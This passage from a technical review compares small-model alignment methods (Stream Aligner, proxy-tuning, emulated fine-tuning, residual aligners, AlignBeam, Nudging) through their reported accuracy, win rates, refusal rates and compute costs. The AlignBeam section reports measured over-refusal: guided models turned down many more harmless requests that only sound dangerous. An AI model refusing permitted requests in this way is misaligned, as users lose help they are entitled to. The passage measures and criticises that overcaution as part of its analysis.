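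The identity of the 2B model is also unclear. Lou and colleagues call it "Llama3.2-2B-Instruct" in both the preprint and the published paper, but Meta released *Llama 3.2* (2024) only in sizes of 1B, 3B, 11B and 90B. Elsewhere, they say the 2B Stream Aligner started from Google's Gemma 1.1 2B. Proxy-tuning normally needs two models with the same vocabulary, which Gemma and Llama 3 don't have, so the proxy-tuning part of the test may have used a 1B or 3B Llama model.

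The difference would hardly affect the cost, since even a 3B model is much smaller than a 70B one, but it could affect the explanation. Meta made the 1B and 3B models by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, then trained them on the token probabilities of the 8B and 70B versions. A small aligner based on one of them would have learned from a 70B model before it was trained as an aligner.

### Different sizes with the same method

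To test replacement, the method has to stay the same while the size changes. Lou and colleagues report two such comparisons, both on MATH.

| Upstream model | Stream Aligner | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 8B | 3.5 |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 70B, 15 rounds | 3.6 |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 70B, up to 20 rounds | 4.1 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 2B | 6.1 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 8B | 11.3 |

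With the 70B upstream model, the 8B aligner looks like a good replacement for the 70B one. It does 0.1 points worse after 15 rounds, or 0.6 points worse if the 70B aligner gets five more rounds. The paper doesn't report how much the 8B aligner would gain from those extra rounds.

The test set had 700 problems, so each problem is worth 0.14 points. A gain of 25 correct answers is 3.57 points, which becomes 3.5 if truncated to one decimal and 3.6 if rounded. The 8B and 70B aligners may therefore have gained the same number of correct answers. The extra rounds added about four more.

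The results come from single runs and have no error bars, although the models choose their tokens partly at random. If the 8B and 70B aligners led to different results on 10% of the problems, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 2.3 points either way. The total gain is only 3.6 points, so the 70B aligner could be considerably better without the test detecting it. The gain itself, a net 25 answers, is statistically significant only if the aligner changed the outcome, for better or worse, on fewer than about 160 problems.

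With the 8B upstream model, the 2B aligner can replace the larger one only if the developer can accept a loss of 5.2 points. It achieves 54% of the larger aligner's gain. The gap is about 36 problems out of 700, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The number of problems may have differed slightly from 700, because the upstream model's apparent baseline of 13.75% isn't a possible score on exactly 700.

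The 2B aligner took nearly half as long as the 8B one. One would expect a smaller saving from parameter counts alone, since the upstream model and aligner total 10 billion parameters with the small aligner and 16 billion with the large one. The smaller aligner also stopped improving sooner. A 0.5B aligner raised accuracy too, but the paper doesn't state by how much.

Lou and colleagues argue that the performance gap between the small and large aligners is narrow compared with the usual difference in ability between models of different sizes, and conclude that the method draws out what the upstream model already knows. The results for the 70B upstream model fit this explanation better than those for the 8B one. A weak upstream model has less knowledge to draw out, so more of the gain has to come from the aligner. The 2B and 8B aligners also come from different model families, so size may not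 explain the whole gap.

The same study compares Stream Aligner with ordinary fine-tuning on Llama3-8B-Instruct. Supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, DPO raised it by 0.3, and Stream Aligner raised it by 5.8. The text doesn't give the aligner's size. Unlike the other methods, Stream Aligner had the help of a second model, so the comparison is tilted in its favour if deployment cost matters.

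### How far a correction can take the upstream model

The method works only if the upstream model can use text it didn't write. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested this on 15 open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

In one test, Li and Goyal chose mathematics problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts, gave it the first 20 to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning, and let it finish. No model solved more than 9.2% of the problems shared by all the models. A model did no better when the guidance came from the larger model it had learned from in training. Scores on coding problems reached 47.3%, but Li and Goyal note that most of the guiding text already contained the answer.

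Although a single corrected sentence is very different from a long piece of reasoning placed at the start, the result suggests that the upstream model's own ability limits how much correct guidance can help. If so, a larger aligner would face the same limit as a small one, which could explain why the 8B and 70B aligners produced small, nearly equal gains. The limit wouldn't apply to an aligner that solved the problem itself and wrote the answer into its corrections.

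In another test, Li and Goyal interrupted models on problems they could normally solve and inserted reasoning about a different question. The models still solved an average of 74.9% of the mathematics problems, but the rate varied widely between models and had little to do with ability. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 at mathematics, recovered in only 33.4% of cases, while Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 98.4%. An aligner should rarely insert anything so irrelevant, but a developer can't assume that a stronger upstream model will be better at ignoring a bad correction.

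### Why the published helpfulness figures differ

Lou and colleagues report a maximum improvement in helpfulness of 41.2% in the published paper's abstract, but 76.1% in the abstract on the conference's web page. They report 36.0% for harmlessness in both. The figures are win-rate gains for a 2B aligner with Llama2-70B-Chat, and a table in the preprint shows where each comes from.

| Corrected by | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
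|---|---|---|
| Stream Aligner, round 0 | 46.9% | −30.6% |
| Stream Aligner, round 3 | 76.1% | 9.7% |
| Stream Aligner, round 4 | 73.4% | −23.1% |
| Stream Aligner, round 7 | 41.2% | 36.0% |
| Stream Aligner, round 10 | 9.9% | 22.2% |
| Aligner | 21.3% | 7.2% |

Helpfulness peaked at 76.1% in round 3, and harmlessness peaked at 36.0% in round 7, when helpfulness was 41.2%. The web page combines the two peaks, which no single setting achieved together. The published abstract correctly pairs 36.0% with 41.2%, but 41.2% was not the maximum for helpfulness.

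By round 10, helpfulness had fallen to less than half of Aligner's, which Lou and colleagues attribute to the answers becoming too wordy. The instruction to improve even neutral sentences may have contributed, since adding detail is an easy way to improve a sentence. A developer would have to choose when to stop, and the paper describes no separate set of questions for making that choice. Picking the best round from the test results makes the method look better than it would on new questions.

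The harmlessness figures also swing by more than 30 points from one round to the next. Lou and colleagues blame an unstable evaluation, and a more specific cause may be that few comparisons counted toward each figure. Excluding an initial zero, there are 21 harmlessness figures for the two versions of Stream Aligner, and 19 of them match fractions with denominators of 31 or less. For example, 36.0% is 9/25, 45.5% is 5/11 and −5.6% is −1/18. Only about 30% of percentages with one decimal place match such a fraction, and only five of the 21 helpfulness figures do. Each harmlessness figure therefore probably rests on a few dozen comparisons at most, even though the test set had 700 questions. GPT-4 may have called most pairs equally harmful, and the calculation may have left those ties out. If the 36.0% came from 17 wins and 8 losses, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about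 one time in nine.

On mathematics, accuracy rose with the number of rounds. The 8B upstream model needed four rounds to beat its uncorrected score, and the 70B model needed six. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the additional correction. But they describe the answers from early rounds as short, which suggests that the text stopped after the last round. An answer that stops after two sentences rarely contains the result, so part of the increase probably comes from letting the answer finish.

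A second version avoids this problem by continuing the answer after the last correction. After one round, it beat the uncorrected model on mathematics and gained 40.5% on helpfulness, where the gain peaked at 54.3% after four rounds. According to the paper, Stream Aligner writes the rest of the answer, but that name could refer to either the aligner or the whole system. The reported gain with no corrections is exactly 0.0, as we would expect if the upstream model writes the rest. In that case, one corrected sentence is enough to improve the upstream model's solutions, which is the paper's best evidence for early correction. If the aligner writes the rest, the result suggests that the aligner can solve these problems by itself.

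The tests cover only conversation and mathematics, and the mathematics problems appear to come from the easier levels of MATH. No one seems to have published an independent replication, although Lou and colleagues have released their code.

### Delay and the cost of re-reading

Lou and colleagues found that Aligner took ten times as long as Stream Aligner to show its first token when the aligners were the same size. This roughly matches the worked example, where the full draft takes 2.7 seconds to write and a first sentence of 40 tokens takes 0.27 seconds.

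Stream Aligner also took only 0.80 times as long per token. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the smaller, faster aligner writing more of the tokens. But in the loop they describe, each model writes every sentence once, as in whole-answer correction. Their explanation makes sense if the aligner's sentences are longer than the drafts. At the speeds in the worked example, an 8B aligner that made each sentence 38% longer would cut the time per token to 0.80 times its previous value, but the whole answer would take about 10% longer. A lower time per token therefore doesn't show that the user gets the full answer sooner.

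Sentence-level correction can also require extra computation that whole-answer correction avoids. If the aligner changes a sentence, the upstream model's cache for the draft is invalid from the first changed token onward, and the model has to read the corrected text from there before it can continue. If the aligner copies the sentence unchanged, the cache stays valid.

In the worked example, the upstream model normally uses 70 trillion operations. If all ten sentences change from their first word, it has to re-read 400 tokens at 140 billion operations each, which adds 56 trillion operations, or 80%. The aligner also has to re-read some tokens, because its next input contains the corrected sentence without the draft. The table shows the extra computation with a 2B aligner, assuming that corrected sentences are as long as the drafts and that both models keep their caches.

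| Sentences changed | Upstream re-reading | 2B aligner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 10 | 24% | 6% | 30% |
| All 10 | 80% | 7% | 87% |

When many sentences change, most of the extra computation comes from the upstream model, and a smaller aligner doesn't reduce that part. A 70B aligner would still add far more computation than a 2B one, 340% if every sentence changed. Replacing it with the 2B aligner would cut the system's total computation by 57%, compared with 62% for whole-answer correction.

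Re-reading takes much less time than these percentages suggest, because the model reads tokens in parallel. Liao and colleagues note that scoring a short existing passage takes about as long as generating one token. On that basis, re-reading all ten sentences would add about 0.07 seconds to the 2.7 seconds of writing, and more on a busy system. The two models also have to take turns ten times, which adds software overhead, as in speculative decoding.

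Re-reading can require much more computation when the upstream model is used through an API. Each round is a new request that contains the question and all the text so far. If the provider doesn't keep the cache between requests, the upstream model in the example reads 2,700 extra tokens over ten rounds, which adds 540% to its computation. The number of extra tokens grows roughly with the square of the number of sentences.

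### Later methods that act between sentences

Several newer methods also intervene partway through an answer, but most give the second model an easier task than rewriting. *SentGuard* (2026) introduces a safety guard that checks text sentence by sentence as the upstream model writes, holding the text in a buffer during each check. The guard detects unsafe content earlier than existing guards and adds little overhead.

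A corrector doesn't have to be a language model. The system in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) extracts mathematical claims while the model is writing and checks them without any extra model calls. When a check fails, the system stops the model, discards everything after the faulty step, and adds a short note in the model's own style, saying, for example, that the left side of an equation is −0.193147 and the right side is 0.140186. The model has to redo the step itself. The faulty line stays in the text so that the note can refer to it, which also means the model doesn't have to re-read a rewritten sentence. The method can catch only errors that a program can check, so it would not have helped with the earlier advice about sleeping pills.

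Adding text where none is needed can be harmful. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) inserted prompts for further checking just before a model gave its final answer to school mathematics problems. Doing this on every problem reduced accuracy by 11.7 to 36.0%, depending on the prompt. An aligner that can copy a sentence unchanged can avoid such unnecessary changes, but only if it correctly identifies the sentence as already good.

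In *W2S-AlignTree* (2025), small models guide a search through possible continuations instead of writing corrections. When the study replaced a pair of 1B Llama models with a pair of 0.5B Qwen models, several upstream models still improved significantly. It concludes that the method doesn't depend on a particular family or scale of guide. But both pairs were very small, so the test doesn't show whether much larger guides would do better.

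If the upstream model's weights are available, developers can also train it to correct its own steps. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) teaches a model to write three kinds of step: ordinary reasoning, a statement that the previous step was wrong, and a corrected version of that step. The training first improves the model's individual steps and then teaches it to correct them, because a model that reasons poorly makes errors when judging and revising steps.

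## Guiding every token

Token-level guidance relies even more on the upstream model than sentence-level correction does. The second model writes none of the text the user reads, and the upstream model's knowledge helps determine every token. A small second model might be enough, especially if it mainly has to supply a style of answering.

### Adding the effect of tuning

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, introduced emulated fine-tuning. It uses three models with the same vocabulary. The upstream model is large and has had only pretraining, the initial training on a large amount of text. Beside it run a small pretrained model and a version of that small model that developers have tuned to follow instructions. At every step, the system combines their probabilities for the next token:

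log p = log p_large untuned + (log p_small tuned − log p_small untuned) − constant

The constant makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The term in brackets measures what tuning changed in the small model. At about the same time, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) developed proxy-tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, which applies the same formula to raw scores. The result is identical because, at each step, a model's raw scores differ from its log-probabilities by the same amount for every token.

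Mitchell and colleagues derive the formula by treating tuning as a search for high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the untuned model. The best solution to that problem multiplies each answer's original probability by the exponential of its reward:

p_tuned = p_untuned × exp(reward) ÷ constant

Solving for the reward gives log(p_tuned ÷ p_untuned), apart from a constant. Every tuned model therefore implies a reward, even if its developers never used one. Emulated fine-tuning applies the small pair's implied reward to the large model.

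One of their examples is the birthplace of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. Suppose the answer so far is "Yo-Yo Ma was born in" and only three tokens can follow. The numbers here are invented.

| Next token | Large untuned | Small untuned | Small tuned | Factor (tuned ÷ untuned) | Large × factor | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.075 |
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.54 | 0.675 |
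| Beijing | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.250 |

The large model alone would most likely give the year, which is correct but doesn't answer the question. The small tuned model is more likely to name a place, but it gives the wrong city a slightly higher probability than Paris. Together they give Paris, because the pair of small models raises the probability of both cities by about the same factor and the large model gives Paris the higher probability.

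The formula can also be written as the small tuned model's probability multiplied by the ratio of the two untuned models' probabilities. That ratio can become extreme for unlikely tokens, whose probabilities small models estimate poorly. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the ratio for tokens to which the small tuned model gave a low probability. Factual errors fell from 0.300 to 0.289 per question at the mildest setting but rose to about 0.35 at two stricter ones, so the plain formula did about as well as the best of these variants.

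### A 7B pair against a 70B pair

This formula allows an unusually clean test of whether a small aligner can replace a large one. If the guiding pair is as large as the upstream model and comes from the same family, the two untuned terms cancel, leaving the large tuned model. Comparing proxy-tuning with direct tuning therefore also compares a small guiding pair with a full-size one, while the method, the upstream model and the task stay the same.

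Liu and colleagues published such comparisons for Llama 2, a 2023 model family now of historical interest. The upstream model in this table is the untuned 70B version.

| Task | 7B tuned, alone | 70B untuned, alone | 70B with 7B pair | 70B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions (win rate) | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
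| TruthfulQA, written answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9% | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| School mathematics | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| School mathematics, tuned for the task | 40.6% | 9.6% | 53.9% | 67.9% |
| Trivia, tuned for the task | 55.8% | 45.2% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Python functions, tuned for code | 68.9% | 62.0% | 70.7% | 89.2% |

For avoiding toxic text and answering trivia, the 7B pair could replace the 70B pair with almost no loss. On everyday instructions, its win rate was 2.4 points lower, although the win rate doesn't correct for length and the opponent was an early OpenAI model that was easy to beat. The 7B pair did better on written TruthfulQA answers because its answers were more often true (92.3% against 85.8%). On mathematics and code, it scored 14 to 20 points lower, a loss almost no developer would accept.

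Trivia probably transfers well because the facts come from the upstream model's pretraining, and the small pair has to supply only the form of the answer. It did so reliably in the version tuned for mathematics, where more than 99.7% of answers put the result after four hash signs, a format that only the small tuned model had learned. For solving the problems, however, the small pair passes on the gains from tuning a 7B model, which are smaller than those from tuning a 70B model.

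The limit is clearest on coding tasks. With the 13B upstream model, the combined system wrote correct Python functions less often than the 7B code model alone (65.7% against 68.9%). On a second test, of data-science problems, even the 70B upstream model with the 7B pair scored 50.6%, below the 7B code model's 53.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining doesn't help once a model has specialised. Most of the coding skill came from the second model, so the result depended heavily on how good that model was.

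The paper's best-known figure is that proxy-tuning closes 88% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 70B models, averaged over the first five rows of the table. The untuned model is a very weak starting point because it often fails to answer the question. By the same calculation, the tuned 7B model alone closes about 76% of the gap. The 88% average also includes more than 100% of the gap closed on written TruthfulQA answers, which offsets only 53% on mathematics.

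Mitchell and colleagues used a more demanding starting point, scoring the small tuned model as 0 and the large tuned model as 1. They used three model families and 512 questions. Combining small tuning with large pretraining captured nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy. Combining large tuning with small pretraining gained more in helpfulness. On this evidence, factual accuracy depends mainly on the upstream model, while helpfulness depends more on the size of the guiding pair.

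GPT-4 judged both qualities. In a check on 100 answers, about half of which contained a factual error, it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained one. Mitchell and colleagues re-examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. They conclude that hurried annotators are less reliable than GPT-4, which is plausible, but the factual results still rest on one model's judgement.

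The pattern also appears in single tokens. With the 13B upstream model, proxy-tuning changed the most likely token at 13.5% of positions in mathematics and 24.6% in the toxicity test, and the effect was largest near the start of an answer. In equations, it shifted the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 on the left-hand side, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right, where it states the result. The tokens it promoted most included openings such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth".

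These findings date from when tuning mostly taught a model how to answer. Tuning now focuses more on mathematics and code, the abilities that the 7B pair transferred worst, so a similar test with current models might well favour the full-size pair more.

### Changing the strength of guidance

A developer can scale the guidance without retraining because it is a separate term. Liu and colleagues multiplied the difference between the small models by a number from 0.2 to 2. Answers to TruthfulQA became more truthful as the number rose but were most informative at 0.4, probably because strong guidance made the system decline more questions.

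Mitchell and colleagues blended two rewards, one from a 7B model tuned only for helpfulness and one from a 7B model tuned only for harmlessness. Changing the weight between them shifted the system smoothly between helpfulness and harmlessness. A 70B upstream model gave better combinations of the two than a 7B one. The method requires three small models alongside the large one, because both tuned models must be compared with the untuned 7B model.

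### The burden of two extra models

In the worked example, running a pair of 7B models beside the 70B upstream model adds 14 trillion operations, a 20% increase, and 28 GB of weights. The pair needs about as much computation as a single 7B whole-answer aligner but twice the memory, and all three models must be synchronized at every token.

That coordination takes time. Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuning took about 1.5 times as long as a directly tuned model at 70B, and about 2.4 times as long at 13B. Most of the delay came from running the three models one after another. A pilot version that ran them at the same time on three processors was about as fast as a tuned model on one.

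Speculative decoding can recover much of the lost time, since one of the small models is already a good drafter. In Mitchell and colleagues' version, the small tuned model drafts several tokens and the two untuned models check them together. On factual questions, this raised the speed of a 70B model with a 7B pair from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens a second. The directly tuned 70B model generated 9.3 tokens a second without a drafter, but the same 7B model could have sped it up too.

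Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Reward Tuning*, remove one of the two small models. They don't tune a small model and then compare it with its untuned version. Instead, they train a single model to produce the difference directly, as a reward for each possible next token:

log p = log p_untuned + reward − constant

During training, the untuned model is small and stays fixed, and the reward model learns scores that make the combination predict good answers. At deployment, the developer swaps in a larger or newer untuned model with the same vocabulary. The table gives the average time per token in milliseconds.

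| Reward model and upstream model | Upstream alone | Emulated fine-tuning | Portable Reward Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 13B | 26.0 | 39.8 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3 8B | 17.1 | 24.4 | 22.7 |

The extra time fell by 87% in the first case but only 23% in the second, whereas one would expect a fall of about half. How the models share the hardware must therefore matter as much as the number of models. Accuracy on school mathematics and instruction following was comparable to that of emulated fine-tuning.

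This method needs a specially trained reward model, so a developer can't use an existing chat model instead. The result also depends on what the small model can learn. With Falcon 3, a 1B reward model made 7B and 10B upstream models worse at writing code. Chijiwa and colleagues explain that the 1B model had barely improved at code during training, so its rewards were little more than noise to the larger models.

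### Multiplying two models' probabilities

The Residual Alignment Model, from *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, also needs only one extra model. It multiplies the upstream model's probability for an answer by the aligner's:

p_system(answer) = p_upstream(answer) × p_aligner(answer) ÷ constant

The aligner is an ordinary language model, so an answer scores highly only if both models find it likely. Its training loss has two parts:

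loss = average of [−log p_aligner(good answer) + α × log p_aligner(upstream model's answer)]

The first part makes good answers more likely. The second makes the upstream model's own answers less likely, so that the aligner learns what the upstream model lacks. The weight α is small, between 0.00001 and 0.1 in the tests. When the training data has preferred and rejected answers, the rejected answer replaces the upstream model's answer. The same aligner can then serve several upstream models.

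The derivation of this loss is weaker than Aligner's. Aligner's training lowers an upper bound on the whole system's loss, but the Residual Alignment Model's training lowers a lower bound, so the true loss can stay high while the bound falls. The second part of the training loss can also fall without limit as the aligner's probability for the upstream model's answers approaches zero, which may be why α has to be small.

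To generate text, the system repeats three steps for each token:

1. Propose: the upstream model draws several candidates for the next token.
2. Align: the aligner gives each candidate a weight equal to its own probability for that token.
3. Reduce: the program divides the weights by their sum and draws one candidate.

Suppose the upstream model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1, while the aligner gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. The products are 0.36 and 0.06, so A should be chosen 86% of the time. Ten draws from the upstream model would typically give nine As and one B. Weighting each draw by the aligner's probability gives totals of 3.6 for A and 0.6 for B, so A's share is again 86%.

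The paper's appendix describes a shortcut that doesn't preserve this result. It blocks every token that the upstream model didn't propose and samples from the aligner's probabilities for the rest. Each of these tokens counts once, however often the upstream model proposed it, so the small aligner alone determines which one is chosen. If both A and B are among the candidates, A is chosen only 40% of the time.

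A further rule limits the damage this can do. The system measures the KL divergence between the two models' distributions, which is 0 when they are identical. If it exceeds 0.1, the system ignores the aligner for that token, so the aligner can influence only tokens on which the two models already roughly agree. In the example, the divergence is about 0.55, so the system would use only the upstream model. If one model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other gave them 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence would be about 0.08, and the system would use the aligner.

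### Gains with 1B and 3B aligners

The main tests pair a 1B aligner with an 8B Llama model and a 3B aligner with a 14B Qwen model. (The Llama aligner is listed as 3B in the set-up description but 1B in the results.) At the same sizes, Aligner usually made these upstream models' answers worse. The table gives length-controlled win rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Test and upstream model | Upstream alone | With residual aligner |
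|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B, lightly tuned | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B, after SFT | 8.6% | 10.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Qwen 14B, lightly tuned | 12.5% | 15.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Qwen 14B, after SFT | 17.5% | 17.9% |
| Helpfulness, Llama 8B, after DPO | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| Helpfulness, Qwen 14B, after DPO | 74.5% | 75.4% |
| Harmlessness, Llama 8B, after DPO | 73.1% | 79.9% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen 14B, after DPO | 71.4% | 74.8% |

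A small aligner clearly helps here. The win rate rose in all 16 combinations of task and upstream model that the paper covers, with either judge and with or without the correction for length, although most of these gains are too small individually to rule out chance.

The paper's summary makes the benefit easy to overestimate. It reports an average win-rate increase of 20.0% on everyday instructions for the lightly tuned models, but this is a relative increase. A rise from 5.06% to 6.46%, for example, counts as 28%. Measured in percentage points, the average increase is only 1.3.

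### The size test from 0.5B to 8B

The developers then varied the aligner's size from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, kept the upstream models fixed, and used a Qwen judge to score helpfulness and harmlessness. Performance rose with aligner size, by an average of 2.4% for Llama and 2.1% for Qwen. The developers conclude that a small aligner can give results comparable to a large one's, but add that larger aligners deserve further study.

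They don't define the average. It could be the growth from each size to the next or from the smallest to the largest, and it presumably combines helpfulness and harmlessness. Since their other averages are relative increases in win rate, this one probably is too.

On either reading, the growth is small compared with the win rate but large compared with the aligner's benefit. After SFT, the Llama upstream model has a helpfulness win rate of 57.7% with this judge, and the 1B aligner raises it by 2.3 points to 60.0%. Growth of 2.4% on 60.0% would add another 1.4 points, making the larger aligner's gain about 60% bigger than the 1B aligner's. If the growth applies to each of the two steps from 1B to 3B to 8B, the 8B aligner would score 2.9 points higher than the 1B aligner, more than doubling the gain.

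The paper shows error bars only in a chart, without numbers. With 300 test questions and a win rate near 60%, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way. Comparing aligners on the same questions reduces it somewhat, but a difference of 1.4 or even 2.9 points could still easily be due to chance. The test can rule out a very large effect of aligner size, but it can't show that a 1B aligner matches an 8B one.

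The rule about disagreement also makes the aligners harder to compare. If it leads the system to ignore the aligner at most positions, the answers will be similar whatever the aligner's size or ability. Counting how often the system used each aligner would show whether this happened.

### Why normalising each token changes the result

The formula for the Residual Alignment Model applies to whole answers, but the system generates one token at a time. The paper claims that multiplying the models' probabilities and rescaling them at each token gives the same distribution as doing so over whole answers. This is false in general, and a two-token answer is enough to show it.

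Suppose both models give the first tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each. After A, both models are certain of the same second token. After B, both are evenly split between the same two second tokens. We can measure how well the models agree after each first token by multiplying their probabilities for each second token and adding the products. After A the sum is 1 × 1 = 1. After B it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

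| First token | Product for first token | Sum over continuations | Weight over whole answers | Whole-answer probability | Token-by-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Rescaling over whole answers favours A because it accounts for the later tokens, while rescaling at the first token splits the probability evenly because the two products are equal there. The paper's proof wrongly replaces a sum over whole answers with a product of separate sums for each token. That step is valid only if the later sums are the same whichever token came first, and here they are 1 and 0.5.

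Emulated fine-tuning also rescales token by token, but Mitchell and colleagues call this an approximation, because nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers. The Residual Alignment Model's measured gains are still valid despite the error, because they come from the system as it runs. However, that system differs from the one the training loss describes. Token-by-token guidance can't take later tokens into account. If an opening such as "Sure" leads only to answers that the aligner would treat as harmful, the whole-answer formula would make "Sure" unlikely at once, while the token-level version depends on the aligner's probability for that one word.

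### Working without a shared vocabulary

All the methods so far need a small model with the upstream model's vocabulary, and for many upstream models none exists.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) combines models with different vocabularies by having them predict the next byte, the unit in which computers store text, rather than the next token. With this method, a pair of OLMo 2 1B models, one tuned and one untuned, guided an untuned Llama 3.1 8B. The combination consistently did better than either the Llama model or the small tuned model alone.

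AlignBeam, by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), uses text as a bridge. It aims to restore refusals in models that have become less safe through training on medicine, finance or mathematics. At each step, the system takes the 50 tokens that a small, safe model considers most likely, turns each into text, and looks up that text in the upstream model's vocabulary. Where it finds a single matching token, it averages the two models' probabilities:

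new score = α × p_small + (1 − α) × p_upstream

By default, α is 0.5, and the system drops tokens without a single match and rescales the rest. When the models come from different families, it drops about 12% of tokens.

The mixing covers only the opening of the answer, normally six tokens. The system starts three answers with different first tokens, guides each opening, and lets the upstream model finish all three alone. A small judge model then picks the safest. This brief guidance is often enough because a refusal usually begins in the first few words. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, guiding three tokens raised the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 17.5% to 92.7%.

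Across five upstream models, the average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on HarmBench, both tests with harmful requests. A 3B model could guide a much larger one, raising the AdvBench refusal rate of Llama 3.1 70B from 16.4% to 87.3%. On WildJailbreak, where longer prompts disguise the harmful request, the average rate rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%. The method also raised the 70B model's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 8.2% to 30.2%.

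AlignBeam takes 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as the upstream model alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, that meant 16.9 seconds per answer instead of 3.3. About 69% of the time goes into finishing the three answers it starts and about 30% into the guided steps after the first, so a smaller second model would save little time. A faster mode starts only one answer, guides three tokens and uses no judge. It takes about twice as long as the upstream model alone and keeps about 80% of the safety gain.

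Chawla and colleagues found that proxy-tuning took 4.9 to 5.4 times as long to run as the upstream model, far more than the 1.5 to 2.4 times that Liu and colleagues measured. Chawla and colleagues ran proxy-tuning in the same set-up with three answers, so their figure includes work that the method doesn't normally need.

They also compared guides of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters from the same family, with an untuned 7B Qwen upstream model.

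| Method and measure | 0.5B guide | 7B guide |
|---|---|---|
| AlignBeam, AdvBench refusals | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| AlignBeam, HarmBench refusals | 70.7% | 94.6% |
| AlignBeam, harmless requests refused | 62.8% | 41.1% |
| Proxy-tuning, AdvBench responses judged safe | 91.0% | 97.5% |
| Proxy-tuning, HarmBench responses judged safe | 62.3% | 88.6% |

With AlignBeam, the 0.5B guide can nearly replace the 7B one on AdvBench. On HarmBench it falls about 25 points short with either method, and with AlignBeam it also refuses many more harmless requests, so the larger guide is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Chawla and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each guide judges when to refuse, rather than to its size. Their test can't separate these two explanations, because the guide with better judgement was also 14 times as large.

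### Visible probabilities

Working with bytes or using text as a bridge still requires access to the upstream model's probabilities. Liu and colleagues tested partial access with GPT-3.5, whose API revealed only the five most likely tokens. They used multiple-choice questions about recent news, for which four tokens, A to D, are enough.

A 7B model trained on news articles and its untuned version served as the guiding pair for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the trained 7B model scored only 37.2% by itself. A second model can therefore help even when it is much weaker than the upstream model. The conditions were favourable, because the training articles came from searches for the test questions. The method also couldn't extend to longer answers, because the API couldn't continue a partly written reply.

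## Letting a small model intervene only sometimes

Guiding every token means running the second model at every step, even though it usually leaves the most likely token unchanged, as in proxy-tuning. If a system could predict which tokens the second model would change, it could let the upstream model write the rest alone, and a small second model would have fewer chances to make the output worse.

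### Supplying a word when the upstream model is unsure

In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) use the upstream model's uncertainty to predict where a small model should intervene. The upstream model has only been pretrained, while the small model has been tuned to follow instructions. To find out where tuning matters, they took answers by large tuned models and looked up each token in the untuned version's distribution. They counted a position as changed by tuning if the token was not among the untuned model's three most likely. The untuned model gave its most likely token a probability below 0.5 at over 80% of these positions, compared with only 11% of all positions.

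The guide's suggestions also have to roughly match what a large tuned model would write. At the changed positions, the large tuned model's choice was among the small tuned model's top three 58 to 88% of the time for Llama 2 and Gemma 2, but only 38 to 47% of the time for OLMo.

In the resulting method, Nudging, the upstream model writes until the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The guide then supplies one word and the upstream model continues. Whole words work better than single tokens. When the guide's token was "Sure", Llama 2 tended to complete it as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. Because the models exchange text, they don't need the same vocabulary.

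In one problem, a girl eats one slice of apple, her sister eats one more than she does, and her brother eats one more than the sister. Llama 2 70B alone adds 1 + 1 + 1 and answers 3. With a 7B guide, the answer begins "Great, let's solve this problem step by step", works through numbered steps and reaches 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Guides mostly supply openings, list numbers and transitions like these.

Fei and colleagues tested guides 7 to 14 times smaller than the upstream model on 11 standard tasks. In most cases the guide supplied about 10% of the tokens. With Gemma 2 the guide supplied about 5%, and the table shows some of the results.

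| Task | 27B untuned | 2B guide alone | 27B with 2B guide | 27B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 6.7% | 63.8% | 74.6% | 85.4% |
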